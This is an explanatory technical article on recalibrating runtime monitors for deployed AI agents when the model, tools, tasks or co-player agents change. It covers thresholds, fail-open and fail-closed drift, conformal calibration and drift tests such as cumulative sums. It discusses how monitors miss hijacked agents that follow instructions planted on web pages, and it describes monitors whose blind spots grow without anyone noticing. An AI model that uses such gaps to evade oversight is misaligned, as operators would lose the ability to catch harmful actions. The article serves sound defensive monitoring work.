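# Recalibrating runtime monitors when an AI agent, its environment or its opponents change

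## What a runtime monitor measures and why its baseline goes out of date

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing one action after another, with little or no human direction. Most agents that companies deploy today run on a large language model, which reads a request, calls a tool such as a mail client or a payment service, reads the result, and picks the next call. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model together with its prompt and tools, so adding a tool changes the policy even if the model stays the same.

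A *runtime monitor* is a program that scores a deployed agent's behaviour or internal state while the agent runs, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The monitors covered here compare the agent with a record of normal operation, much as intrusion detectors have done for computer networks since the 1980s. That record goes out of date when the agent's model is updated, or when its tasks or the other agents it deals with change. The monitor is then *stale*, and it raises too many false alarms or misses what it was built to detect. *Recalibration* means changing the monitor's threshold, score mapping or stored records to bring its error rates back to their targets.

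An agent still needs a monitor after thorough testing before release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system may behave differently when given the same input twice. They use "monitoring" for almost any measurement after release, including field studies and incident reports, so runtime monitors are a small part of their subject. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they still list detecting drift among the unsolved problems.

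### From actions to alarms

For example, an agent might buy office supplies for a firm. Each order, from the employee's request to the payment, is an *episode*. In a normal episode, the agent reads the request, looks up a few suppliers and pays one of them. In a harmful one, the agent follows an instruction planted on a supplier's web page and sends the money to an attacker.

The monitor has to turn such an episode into a number. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents an episode as a sequence of steps, each containing the name of a tool, the arguments the agent passed to it and the text it returned. A detector scores the whole sequence and flags it if the score is at or above a threshold. The paper's detectors read finished episodes, so an analyst who responds to an alarm is investigating something that has already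 happened. A monitor can also act earlier. The one in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) checks a programming agent's next action after the agent has chosen it but before it runs. Scores and thresholds work the same way in both cases.

Some monitors read the agent's internal state instead of its actions. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The probe takes little compute to run, but it depends on one particular model's internals.

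Whatever data a monitor reads, it compares them with a *benign baseline*, a description of normal behaviour. Its builders derive that baseline and set the threshold from a *reference set* of stored benign records. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, treat their calibration data in this way, as a sample of the conditions under which a system is known to perform well. For a robot, they suggest, that could mean records from the environments in which its makers trained and validated it. The baseline therefore describes what was normal when and where the builders collected the records.

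Two rates describe how well the monitor performs at its threshold. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful cases that do. Together they form the monitor's *operating point*. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for a given level of detection.

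A monitor's false-positive rate depends on the mix of benign cases used to measure it. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 12% of ordinary benign episodes but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless episodes that their benchmark includes as difficult cases. If hard negatives become more common, the false-positive rate rises even though the monitor scores each case exactly as before.

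Researchers often prefer a measure that needs no threshold, such as *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *ICare-DT* (2026), a paper on forecasting for intensive-care patients, includes a short proof that AUROC doesn't change under a strictly increasing transformation of all the scores, such as adding the same constant to each, because their order stays the same. AUROC is therefore a good measure of whether a score contains a usable signal, but it can stay the same when the scores have shifted so much that last year's threshold no longer works.

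### Where the change comes from

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to calibrate a monitor and the data the monitor now receives. For the purchasing agent, it has three main sources.

A baseline can go out of date when the agent's model changes, for example when the provider releases a version that looks up every price twice before it pays. Smaller changes matter too. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the only change to an agent on airline tasks was a switch from always choosing the most likely word to sampling with some randomness. The monitor's AUROC for detecting failed episodes fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old reference runs and recovered to 0.814 with new ones.

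The agent's tasks and tools change too. When the firm connects the agent to a new payment service, or starts ordering laboratory equipment as well as paper, the logs fill with tool names and amounts that are not in the reference set. Abbasi and colleagues simulated the loss of familiar tools by masking tool names while keeping the threshold fixed. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% by the time no tool was familiar.

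The remaining source of change is a *co-player*, another agent, opponent or partner, whose actions affect the monitored agent. For example, if a supplier replaces its sales bot with one that opens at a higher price, the purchasing agent makes five counter-offers instead of two. The purchasing agent's behaviour now differs from the baseline even though its model, prompt, tools and task have not changed.

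None of these changes is necessarily harmful, and the double price check probably makes the agent better at its job. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation in language-model systems, measures drift between two consecutive versions as the share of requests on which they choose different outcomes, such as answering a request instead of passing it to a person. It does not treat a nonzero share as a failure, since the new outcome may be better. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues count a shift as harmful to a deployed model's performance only when the model's average loss exceeds its nominal level by more than a tolerance the user set in advance.

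The monitor cannot detect that distinction. Its score measures how far an episode is from old records, or how closely it resembles old examples of harm, and is a proxy for harm only as long as the score and harm stay related. If a high number of tool calls used to be a sign of hijacking, the careful new version will raise the score of every order it handles, including legitimate ones. A version that makes fewer calls would lower every score, and a hijacked episode could then pass for an ordinary one.

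### Moving the scores past a fixed threshold

A made-up example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of benign cases and 75% of harmful ones. An update to the agent's model then either raises all scores by 0.5 or lowers them all by 0.5, while the threshold stays the same.

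| Change in all scores | Benign cases above 2.326 | Harmful cases above 2.326 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |

The last column follows from a standard formula, which *When Less is More* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated text, uses for the same purpose. With normal scores in both groups,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{benign}}^2}}\right),$$

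where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Here the gap between the means is 3 and the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$, which gives $\Phi(2.12) = 0.983$. Moving both groups together leaves the gap alone. An engineer who re-tests the monitor after the update and looks only at AUROC will find nothing wrong in any row of the table.

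*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) names the two failures. A monitor *fails closed* when, after a change, it flags far more benign cases than its operators intended, and it *fails open* when it becomes far more permissive than they intended. The paper sets the thresholds at a doubling and a halving of the false-positive rate. By that rule, the upward shift, which multiplies the rate by 3.4, makes the monitor fail closed, and the downward shift makes it fail open. In one real model update that Shire and Kim measured, an unchanged probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell by 0.0058.

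Failing closed raises detection to 88%, but the operators could have had that rate from the start by setting the threshold half a point lower. They chose not to because they decided the extra false alarms were not worth it. Failing open is harder to notice. If 100 of 10,000 episodes are harmful, the monitor raises about 174 alarms before the change, 99 false and 75 true. After a downward shift it raises about 80. The analysts have less than half as many alarms to review, which probably pleases them, but the number of harmful episodes that raise no alarm has gone from 25 to 43.

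### Three kinds of damage

In the table, the scores moved but the signal stayed intact, so changing the threshold is enough to repair the monitor. After the upward shift, a threshold of 2.826 restores exactly the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% detection rate. Real changes are seldom this simple, because the spread of the scores may change along with their mean, and a threshold that restores the false-positive rate may then not restore detection. Still, activation probes seem to lose performance largely because the signal moves. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes frozen while the models beneath them changed, and found that probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different place from where the old probes measured it.

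A *weakened signal* leaves the benign scores unchanged but lowers the harmful ones. Suppose the mean harmful score drops from 3 to 2, perhaps because the new version of the agent carries out an attacker's instruction with fewer odd-looking steps. Detection falls to 37% and AUROC to 0.921, but the false-positive rate remains at 1%, so a check on benign traffic does not reveal the change. To restore 75% detection, an operator must lower the threshold to 1.326 and accept alarms on 9% of benign cases. No threshold restores both of the old rates. Doing so requires a better score, which may mean retraining the monitor or collecting a new reference set. In the airline experiment, new reference runs were enough to recover most of the loss because that monitor's score depends on the reference.

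Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared the two cases on artificial scores for which the right answer was known. When all the scores shifted together, AUROC did not change, but accuracy at the old threshold dropped from 73.5% to 55%, close to chance. Fitting a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the signal weakened instead, AUROC fell by as much as 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. Varshney built these disturbances by hand, so the results show how much a new threshold can repair but not how often each problem occurs in practice. To tell the two problems apart, Varshney suggests scoring the same inputs with the old and new models and regressing the new scores on the old. If the scores have only shifted together, the intercept changes. Scoring the same inputs is easy for a probe that reads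 fixed prompts but harder for a monitor that scores whole episodes, because a changed agent may take different steps on the same task.

The remaining kind of damage leaves the monitor's two error rates alone. What changes is the *share of harmful cases* in the traffic, and with it the meaning of an alarm. If $\pi$ is that share, the fraction of alarms that are true, known as *precision*, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}},$$

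where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With the original operating point of 1% and 75%, about 60% of alarms are true when 2% of episodes are harmful. When one episode in a thousand is harmful, the figure is 7%. Weaker monitors fare worse: Abbasi and colleagues had a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, which sounds respectable, and at a 2% attack rate it would produce about twelve false alarms for every true one. Recalibrating to the old error rates does nothing here, because the error rates are already where they should be. The operators have to decide whether the old operating point still suits them, or find the staff to read the alarms.

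A rise in the share of harmful episodes lowers detection when operators use unlabeled live traffic to set the threshold so that it flags a constant fraction of episodes. With 1% of episodes harmful, the example monitor flags 1.74% of traffic. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the operators keep flagging 1.74%, the threshold climbs to about 3.4 and detection drops from 75% to 34%. Shire and Kim tested this type of repair on real probes with the same rise from 1% to 5%, and afterwards the probes caught only about 20% to 32% of harmful prompts.

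You can't tell from the number of alarms which kind of damage has occurred. In 10,000 episodes with 100 harmful ones, the upward shift of 0.5 produces about 424 alarms. A monitor whose scores have not shifted produces the same number if harmful episodes have risen to about 440. Raising the threshold by 0.5 is the right response to the shift, but it would cut detection from 75% to 57% if the cause were a rise in attacks.

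## Building a baseline and setting the alarm threshold

An operator has to compare new records with old ones to tell a shift in the scores from a rise in attacks, so someone must decide what the records will contain before the monitor goes live. Those decisions also determine which attacks the monitor can detect and how many false alarms it raises.

### What to record

The easiest record to keep of an agent's work is a list of the tools it called. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) shortens that list by coding each call as one of four letters, roughly for acting, planning, verifying and looking things up. If the purchasing agent reads a request, looks up three suppliers and pays one of them, the run becomes XXXXE, with four Xs for the reading and lookups and an E for the payment. Such strings are easy to compare and contain no customer data, but a run that pays an attacker can produce the same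 string as a legitimate one.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much detection depends on the text of the calls. A classifier that received only the tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of each response reached an AUROC of 0.64 on tasks it had not seen in training. The same kind of classifier reached 0.917 when it received the text of the arguments and responses. Attackers in that dataset mostly changed the tools' inputs and outputs rather than the choice of tools. Even with the text, the detector caught only 37% of attacks that altered just the arguments.

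The advantage of text may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. All the attacks targeted one language model, while the benign sessions came from eight, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that model's style. Still, an operator whose privacy rules forbid storing the text should expect a much weaker monitor.

An activation probe needs the model's internal states as well. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that capturing one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters caused no measurable delay for single requests, but the captured states took up 4 to 41 MiB. At 20 MiB a step, a 50-step episode fills about a gigabyte. Storing only the vector that the probe reads takes far less space, but you can't try a different layer later. You can also store the text and recompute the states when needed, as long as the old model is still available.

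Messages from other agents are easy to leave out of the logs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly include inputs, outputs and runtime data such as timings, but less consistently include the agent's reasoning, its permissions or the messages between agents. Without the supplier's messages, an analyst can see that the purchasing agent now makes five counter-offers, but not the higher opening price that prompted them.

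### Which traffic to include and what to store with it

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, with a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. If a measure follows a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean and 0.13% lie more than three above. The advice is for cost spikes, and AWS's detectors keep adapting to recent data, whereas the thresholds in this section stay fixed until someone changes them.

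The number of weeks is a poor measure of how much data a baseline contains. A firm that places ten orders a week has only 20 to 40 episodes after the recommended period. Perhaps none of them come from the end of a quarter, when its staff order differently. The reference set should cover the regular cycles of the work and every large group of users.

An overall false-positive rate can hide a group that gets most of the alarms. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor flagged 2.7% of benign cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. There were only two false alarms, both in Slack, so the Slack rate is a rough estimate. Separate thresholds for each group would deal with the problem, but each group would then need its own full reference set.

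Builders also have to set the threshold on episodes that weren't used to train the score. A trained score tends to fit its own training data better than new data, so a threshold set on the same episodes will usually be too low. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, splits its successful runs in two for this reason. It estimates the normal course of the scores from one part and the allowed deviation from the other.

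The split between training and test data should separate whole tasks as well as episodes. When Zavrak divided sessions at random, the same tasks appeared in both sets, and the classifier that didn't use text seemed to reach an AUROC of 0.898 instead of 0.64 because it had learned which tools went with which task.

To make it possible to test for staleness later, the operator should store the following with each episode:

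- the raw inputs and tool responses, so that a new model or monitor can process the same material
- the score of every step, along with the threshold in force at the time
- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and monitor, including settings such as how randomly the model samples its words
- the identity of each co-player, and its version if known

Stored scores alone can show that something has changed, but finding out what changed usually requires the rest of the record. Varshney suggests regressing new scores on old ones for the same inputs, which is impossible unless the inputs were kept. Version numbers let an engineer split the records at the date of each change. A supplier will seldom announce that it has replaced its sales bot, so the messages may be the only evidence that a co-player has changed. Raw records are worth keeping even after conversion to a common format because,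 as Wang and colleagues point out, two logs can have the same structure while their fields mean different things.

### Steps, episodes and repeated attempts

A monitor can judge each step or a whole episode. *TrajAD* (2026) checks each step and halts the agent before the next one if something looks wrong, which is what an operator wants when the next step is a payment. However, the staff time spent on false alarms depends on how many episodes are flagged, because an analyst has to open and read the order regardless of how many of its steps were normal.

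If each benign step has a probability $p$ of raising an alarm, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1% and 50 steps, this comes to 39.5%, so a monitor that seems strict at each step would interrupt about two in five legitimate orders.

Steps in the same episode are rarely independent, but Gao gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence. The alarm rate per episode lies between $p$ and $np$, or between 1% and 50% in this example. It is 1% if the same few odd episodes set off the alarm at every step, and 50% if no episode ever sets it off twice. More data on single steps won't show where in this range the true rate falls, so the operator has to measure it by counting the episodes that raise an alarm.

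A monitor can limit false alarms across whole outputs and still act early. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) score every step of a model's output and raise an alarm the first time a score crosses a single threshold. They choose the threshold so that the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm at any step stays within the target. Each output therefore counts once, based on its most suspicious step. On mathematics problems, their monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average.

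A monitor that scores every step of a run can apply one threshold to the run's highest score, or set a separate threshold for each step and divide the permitted false alarms among them. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the two methods for image generators that work in 18 steps. At a 5% false-alarm rate, separate thresholds need at least 359 calibration records, while a single threshold on the highest score needs at least 19. By the same formulas, a 50-step agent with a 1% target would need at least 4,999 records for separate thresholds and 99 for a single one.

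The highest score in an episode depends on the episode's length. Suppose the steps are independent and 1% of 50-step episodes raise an alarm. If an update makes the agent check everything twice and its episodes grow to 100 steps, the rate rises to about 2%, although the individual steps look no stranger than before.

Sometimes even the episode is too small a unit. If the firm's software retries a failed order automatically, one request from an employee may produce several episodes, each with its own chance of a false alarm. In a test of hijacked agents, Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one unit, then recalculated the thresholds for other numbers of attempts. With false alarms capped at 5%, a monitor that read only the visible text detected 36% of harmful cases with one attempt per case and 5% with ten. The number and mix of cases also changed, so retries don't explain the whole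 drop, but an operator can't apply a threshold tested on single attempts to a system that retries.

### The conformal threshold

Once each episode has a single score, an operator can set the threshold with a rule from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that works with the ranks of past scores and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution. The operator sorts the $n$ benign scores from smallest to largest, picks a target false-positive rate $a$, and takes the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, where

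$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor flags any episode that scores above it. With 199 benign episodes and a target of 1%, $k$ is 198, so the threshold is the second-highest score.

This rule works because, if nothing distinguishes a new benign episode from the 199 stored ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all are ranked together. Only two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 200. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the same rule to examples of events that its monitor must not miss, and so controls missed detections instead of false alarms.

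The score has to be strictly above the threshold to raise an alarm. If a monitor also raises an alarm when the score equals the threshold, the threshold must be slightly higher than the $k$-th score. The original calculation in *PrefixGuard* (2026), which gives early warnings of agent failures, added this tiny increment, but lower-precision numbers rounded it away. Benign records that tied with the threshold then counted as alarms, and both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate came out too high in several runs.

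The rule's guarantee requires the stored and new episodes to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution. A changed model, a new tool or a different opponent can break this condition, and the guarantee then no longer applies. The condition may not hold on the first day either. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* bounds its monitor's false-alarm rate only for robot runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs, but the monitor also has to cover tasks that have no calibration runs.

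The guarantee is an average over all the reference sets the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one. With 99 benign episodes and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest score. If the episodes are independent and there are no ties, 37% of such reference sets will produce a threshold whose true false-positive rate is above 1%, because $0.99^{99} = 0.37$. Schirmer and colleagues therefore distinguish control on average from control with high probability, which limits the chance that the operator's reference set produces a threshold with too high a false-positive rate. This stronger guarantee typically requires more data and a more cautious threshold.

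### How many benign episodes are enough

Suppose that a monitor with a fixed threshold raises no alarm in $n$ independent benign episodes. The 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a monitor raises no false alarms in 23 episodes, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 12%. Even a monitor that wrongly flags one episode in ten has about a 9% chance of getting through 23 without an alarm. Bounding the rate at 1% takes 299 episodes without an alarm, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%. An operator who sets the threshold at the highest score in the reference set also needs 299 reference episodes to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

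| Target false-positive rate | Fewest benign episodes for control on average | Fewest for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and an operator who collects no more than that will miss more attacks. In the earlier made-up example, with benign scores centred on 0 and harmful ones on 3, the ideal threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was 2.326 and detected 75% of harmful cases. A threshold set at the highest of 299 benign scores will typically be about 2.83, which detects 57%. With 3,000 benign episodes, the operator can use the 21st-highest score with the same confidence and detect about 70%.

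A threshold set at the highest score also depends entirely on one record. If the reference set had included a hijacked order with a score of 4, the threshold would have been 4 and detection would have fallen to 16%. People should read the top-scoring records before relying on them and remove only the harmful ones, because deleting legitimate but odd orders would make the threshold too low.

The records must also be independent, so even a large dataset may provide too few to set a threshold. Gao tested a monitor on a browser agent that worked in customer-management software. The test data contained 2,237 scored moments before an action but only 28 independent benign units, because the agent had repeated the same few kinds of task. The calibration data had 23 such units. Under the conformal rule, 23 would have been enough for a 5% target, with the highest calibration score as the threshold.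 But Gao required 95% confidence, for which 23 is too few even for a 10% target, so the monitor abstained from setting a threshold. It therefore raised no false alarms, which Gao rightly does not count as a false-positive rate of zero.

### High AUROC, few detections

Gao mainly studies the gap between a good AUROC and a usable alarm. The study covers four prediction tasks and sets thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate within limits of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence. The table gives results for monitors that combine activations with the visible text.

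| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected at 5% budget | Detected at 10% budget | Benign cases flagged at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

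The monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 misses more than a third of the high-stakes inputs at the 5% false-alarm budget. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would accept, while a false-alarm budget allows only thresholds that few benign scores exceed. Another monitor for planted instructions, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget. Gao measured that AUROC over single attempts and the detections over groups of ten, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an operator who had seen only the AUROC would have greatly overestimated how many harmful cases the monitor would catch.

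The results in these rows are weak for different reasons. For high-stakes inputs, Gao had only 69 benign calibration cases, and the threshold was so cautious that it used only a fraction of the budget. More data would probably help. The refusal monitors had 372 such cases and were still weak at 5%. When Gao dropped the confidence requirement for the activations-only version, detection rose only from 72% to 75%, so the benign and harmful scores must overlap near the top.

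For planted instructions, the threshold set in calibration did not hold in testing. After calibration, the monitor that read only activations had a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on its false-alarm rate, but it flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases (18.7%). Gao estimates that the chance of so many false alarms would be about 0.2% if both sets came from the same distribution. The agent and the monitor had not changed, but the user tasks had, which may have been enough to break exchangeability.

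These are four small case studies, and the two that test agents both use the same 7-billion-parameter model, so they can't establish how often activation monitors fail. But they do give good reason to choose a monitor by its detection rate at the operator's budget. In an exploratory run on refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% budget made detection worse.

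A score can also have too few distinct values to offer a usable threshold within the false-alarm budget. The *PrefixGuard* monitors sort partial runs into a limited number of risk states. In 25 of 48 tests with a nominal 10% budget, they raised no alarms because successful runs reached the highest-risk state so often that raising an alarm there would have exceeded the budget. In the best setting, they detected 84% of failures while flagging 8.8% of successful runs.

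### ConfGuard: calibrating on whole trajectories

The conformal rule assumes that the threshold doesn't affect the scores. Some monitors break this assumption by comparing the agent with its own recent past and leaving out whatever they have flagged. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes one for agents that schedule maintenance. A predictor estimates an engine's remaining life from a window of 30 operating cycles, and a language model decides whether to order repairs. Remaining life can't go up, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor checks each estimate against the last few it accepted for that engine and passes the case to a person if the estimate is too far off.

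The target was to escalate no more than 5% of windows from unattacked engines. In simulated turbofan data, a monitor that kept a history of five estimates escalated 14.0% of windows when its thresholds were calibrated on single windows. At the 90th percentile of engines, it escalated a third. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. One rejection can also lead to another, because the monitor leaves rejected estimates out of its history. If the engine's condition has changed, the monitor compares the next estimate with the same old values and may reject that too. The single-window calibration missed this effect because it treated every window as accepted.

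Arunkumar and colleagues then calibrated on whole trajectories, the full series of windows from one engine. They ran the actual monitor on each of $m$ unattacked engines, rejections included, and recorded the share of windows it escalated. They multiplied the old thresholds by the smallest factor for which

$$\frac{(\text{sum of the } m \text{ shares}) + 1}{m+1} \le 0.05.$$

A higher threshold can occasionally cause more escalations, because accepting one more estimate changes every later comparison. The method therefore uses the worst share at the chosen factor or any larger one. The inequality requires at least 19 engines, even if every share is zero. A 1% target requires 99, so with the 50 available the monitor could never raise an alarm.

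With the new thresholds, about 40% higher, the five-estimate monitor escalated 3.4% of windows. In a version that remembered 30 estimates, the longer memory had already kept escalations to 2.7%, which met the target, and the thresholds didn't change. Unlike the guarantee for episodes, this one limits the average share of windows that the monitor escalates per engine. The share for a particular engine can be much higher, and many healthy engines may have at least one false alarm.

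Wider thresholds let more attacks through. In simulated fleets run until the engines failed, calibrating on trajectories reduced false escalations from 9.8% to 3.3%, but the share of healthy windows in which a hidden attacker could trigger an unnecessary repair rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

Another test deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by calibrating the 30-estimate monitor on simulated engines with smooth prediction errors and deploying it on engines that switched between six operating regimes. Over ten repetitions, the monitor escalated an average of 4.0% of windows, still below the target, and 6.1% in the worst repetition. When the calibration and deployment fleets matched, the averages were 2.1% to 3.4% and the worst repetition reached 5.5%, which is allowed because the guarantee covers only averages. The effect of the mismatch was mild in this simulation, but the calibration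 doesn't limit how large it could be under another unfamiliar regime.

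## Detecting that the baseline is stale and finding what changed

The cheapest sign of a stale baseline is the number of alarms, which every monitor already produces. Suppose the purchasing agent's monitor has averaged ten a week. If alarms occur independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly $k$ alarms is

$$\frac{e^{-10}\,10^k}{k!}.$$

A week with 25 or more alarms then has a probability of about 1 in 21,000, which is too unlikely to attribute to chance. A week with three or fewer has a probability of about 1%, so a healthy monitor will have one roughly every two years. The count would have to fall to zero to be as improbable as 25 or more alarms.

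This makes a monitor that has gone quiet harder to notice than one that has become noisy. Suppose the operator investigates any week with at least 19 alarms or at most three, so that each threshold has about a 1% chance of causing a false alert. A single week's count then has a 62% chance of revealing that the alarm rate has doubled, but only a 27% chance of revealing that it has halved. Using the total from four weeks raises the chance of detecting a halved rate to 89%, but by then the monitor has been missing attacks for a month. If only three alarms are expected a week, a week with none will occur 5% of the time even when nothing has changed.

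Real alarms also come in clusters. If one employee's odd order is retried ten times, it can produce ten alarms, so limits based on the monitor's past weekly counts are safer than Poisson limits.

Checking every week at these limits also gives a healthy monitor about a 60% chance of at least one false alert in a year. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows the effect of repeated checking in a method that Li describes as standard industry practice. A language model graded a product's answers, and after every new observation a significance test at the 5% level checked whether the model still agreed with human graders. The test raised a false alert on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

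Sequential tests accumulate evidence across observations and use an alert threshold that accounts for repeated checking. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as detecting a departure from the baseline quickly while controlling false alarms.

### Cumulative sums

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It adds up small departures from the baseline until they amount to something. Let $z_t$ be the monitor's score for episode $t$, measured in standard deviations from the baseline mean. The test starts from $S_0 = 0$ and computes

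$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa).$$

The allowance $\kappa$ is the amount by which a score may exceed the mean without counting as evidence. The test raises an alert when $S_t$ passes a threshold $h$.

With $\kappa = 0.5$ and scores of 0.3, 1.2, −0.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.4, the sum goes 0, 0.7, 0, 1.1, 1.5, 2.4. None of the last three scores is remarkable alone, but the sum grows because all three exceed $\kappa$. The zero floor stops a long run of low scores from pushing the sum far below zero, which would delay later detection. It also means the test only detects increases, so an operator who also wants to detect decreases needs a second sum with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$.

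The second sum is far more sensitive to a quiet monitor than an alarm count is, because it uses every score, including the great majority that are nowhere near the monitor's threshold. In the earlier made-up example, a downward shift of half a standard deviation cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.24%. With $\kappa = 0.25$ and $h = 15$, a standard approximation for independent normal scores implies that the sum would detect this shift after about 57 episodes on average and give a false alert about once in 26,000 episodes. Even at the old 1% rate, an operator would expect less than one alarm in 57 benign episodes, which is too few for an alarm count to show a drop.

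The usual advice is to set $\kappa$ to half the shift one wants to detect. If the actual shift is smaller than $\kappa$, the sum still tends to fall, and it reaches the threshold only after a chance run of high scores. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses the test to decide when an agent should stop relying on stored reasoning, points out that much of the theory on badly tuned sums assumes that this case does not occur.

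Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses cumulative sums within a run to catch agents that begin to loop or lose track of their goal. A small predictor, trained only on healthy runs, forecasts the features of the next step. Its errors are added to three sums: one for the step's text, one for the model's uncertainty about its words, and one for data such as the tool used and the time taken. The largest sum is the score, and Dubey sets a single threshold from the highest scores of healthy validation runs.

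Dubey then calibrated this monitor on the language model Qwen2.5 7B and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. It raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The predictor had learned patterns in Qwen's behavior, so changing the model made both its ranking of runs and its alarm threshold unreliable.

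A cumulative sum also needs time to build up. On a public collection of 1,882 agent runs, Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of failures when the false-alarm rate was limited to 5%. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of going wrong. This delay matters less for detecting stale baselines, because a changed model keeps producing shifted scores week after week.

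A worse problem is a baseline that already contains the drift. If an operator sets up the test during a bad month, it will measure departures from that month's poor performance. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that performance in long dialogues declined from the first turn, so there was no healthy stretch to use as a reference. Even in dialogues designed to remove this early decline, a cumulative-sum rule developed on GPT-4o-mini transferred badly to other models, detecting 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B.

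### Test martingales

To choose $h$, an operator must know how the scores behave when nothing has changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that the classic ways of setting such thresholds are impractical for text, because they require the original distribution to be known or to have a simple form. A *test martingale* does not have this requirement.

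It works like the bankroll of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets repeatedly that new data differ from old data. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the expected bankroll stays at 1. The chance of such a bankroll ever reaching 100 is then at most 1 in 100, by a classic inequality, however long the game lasts. An operator who raises an alert at 100 can therefore check after every episode and still have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alert.

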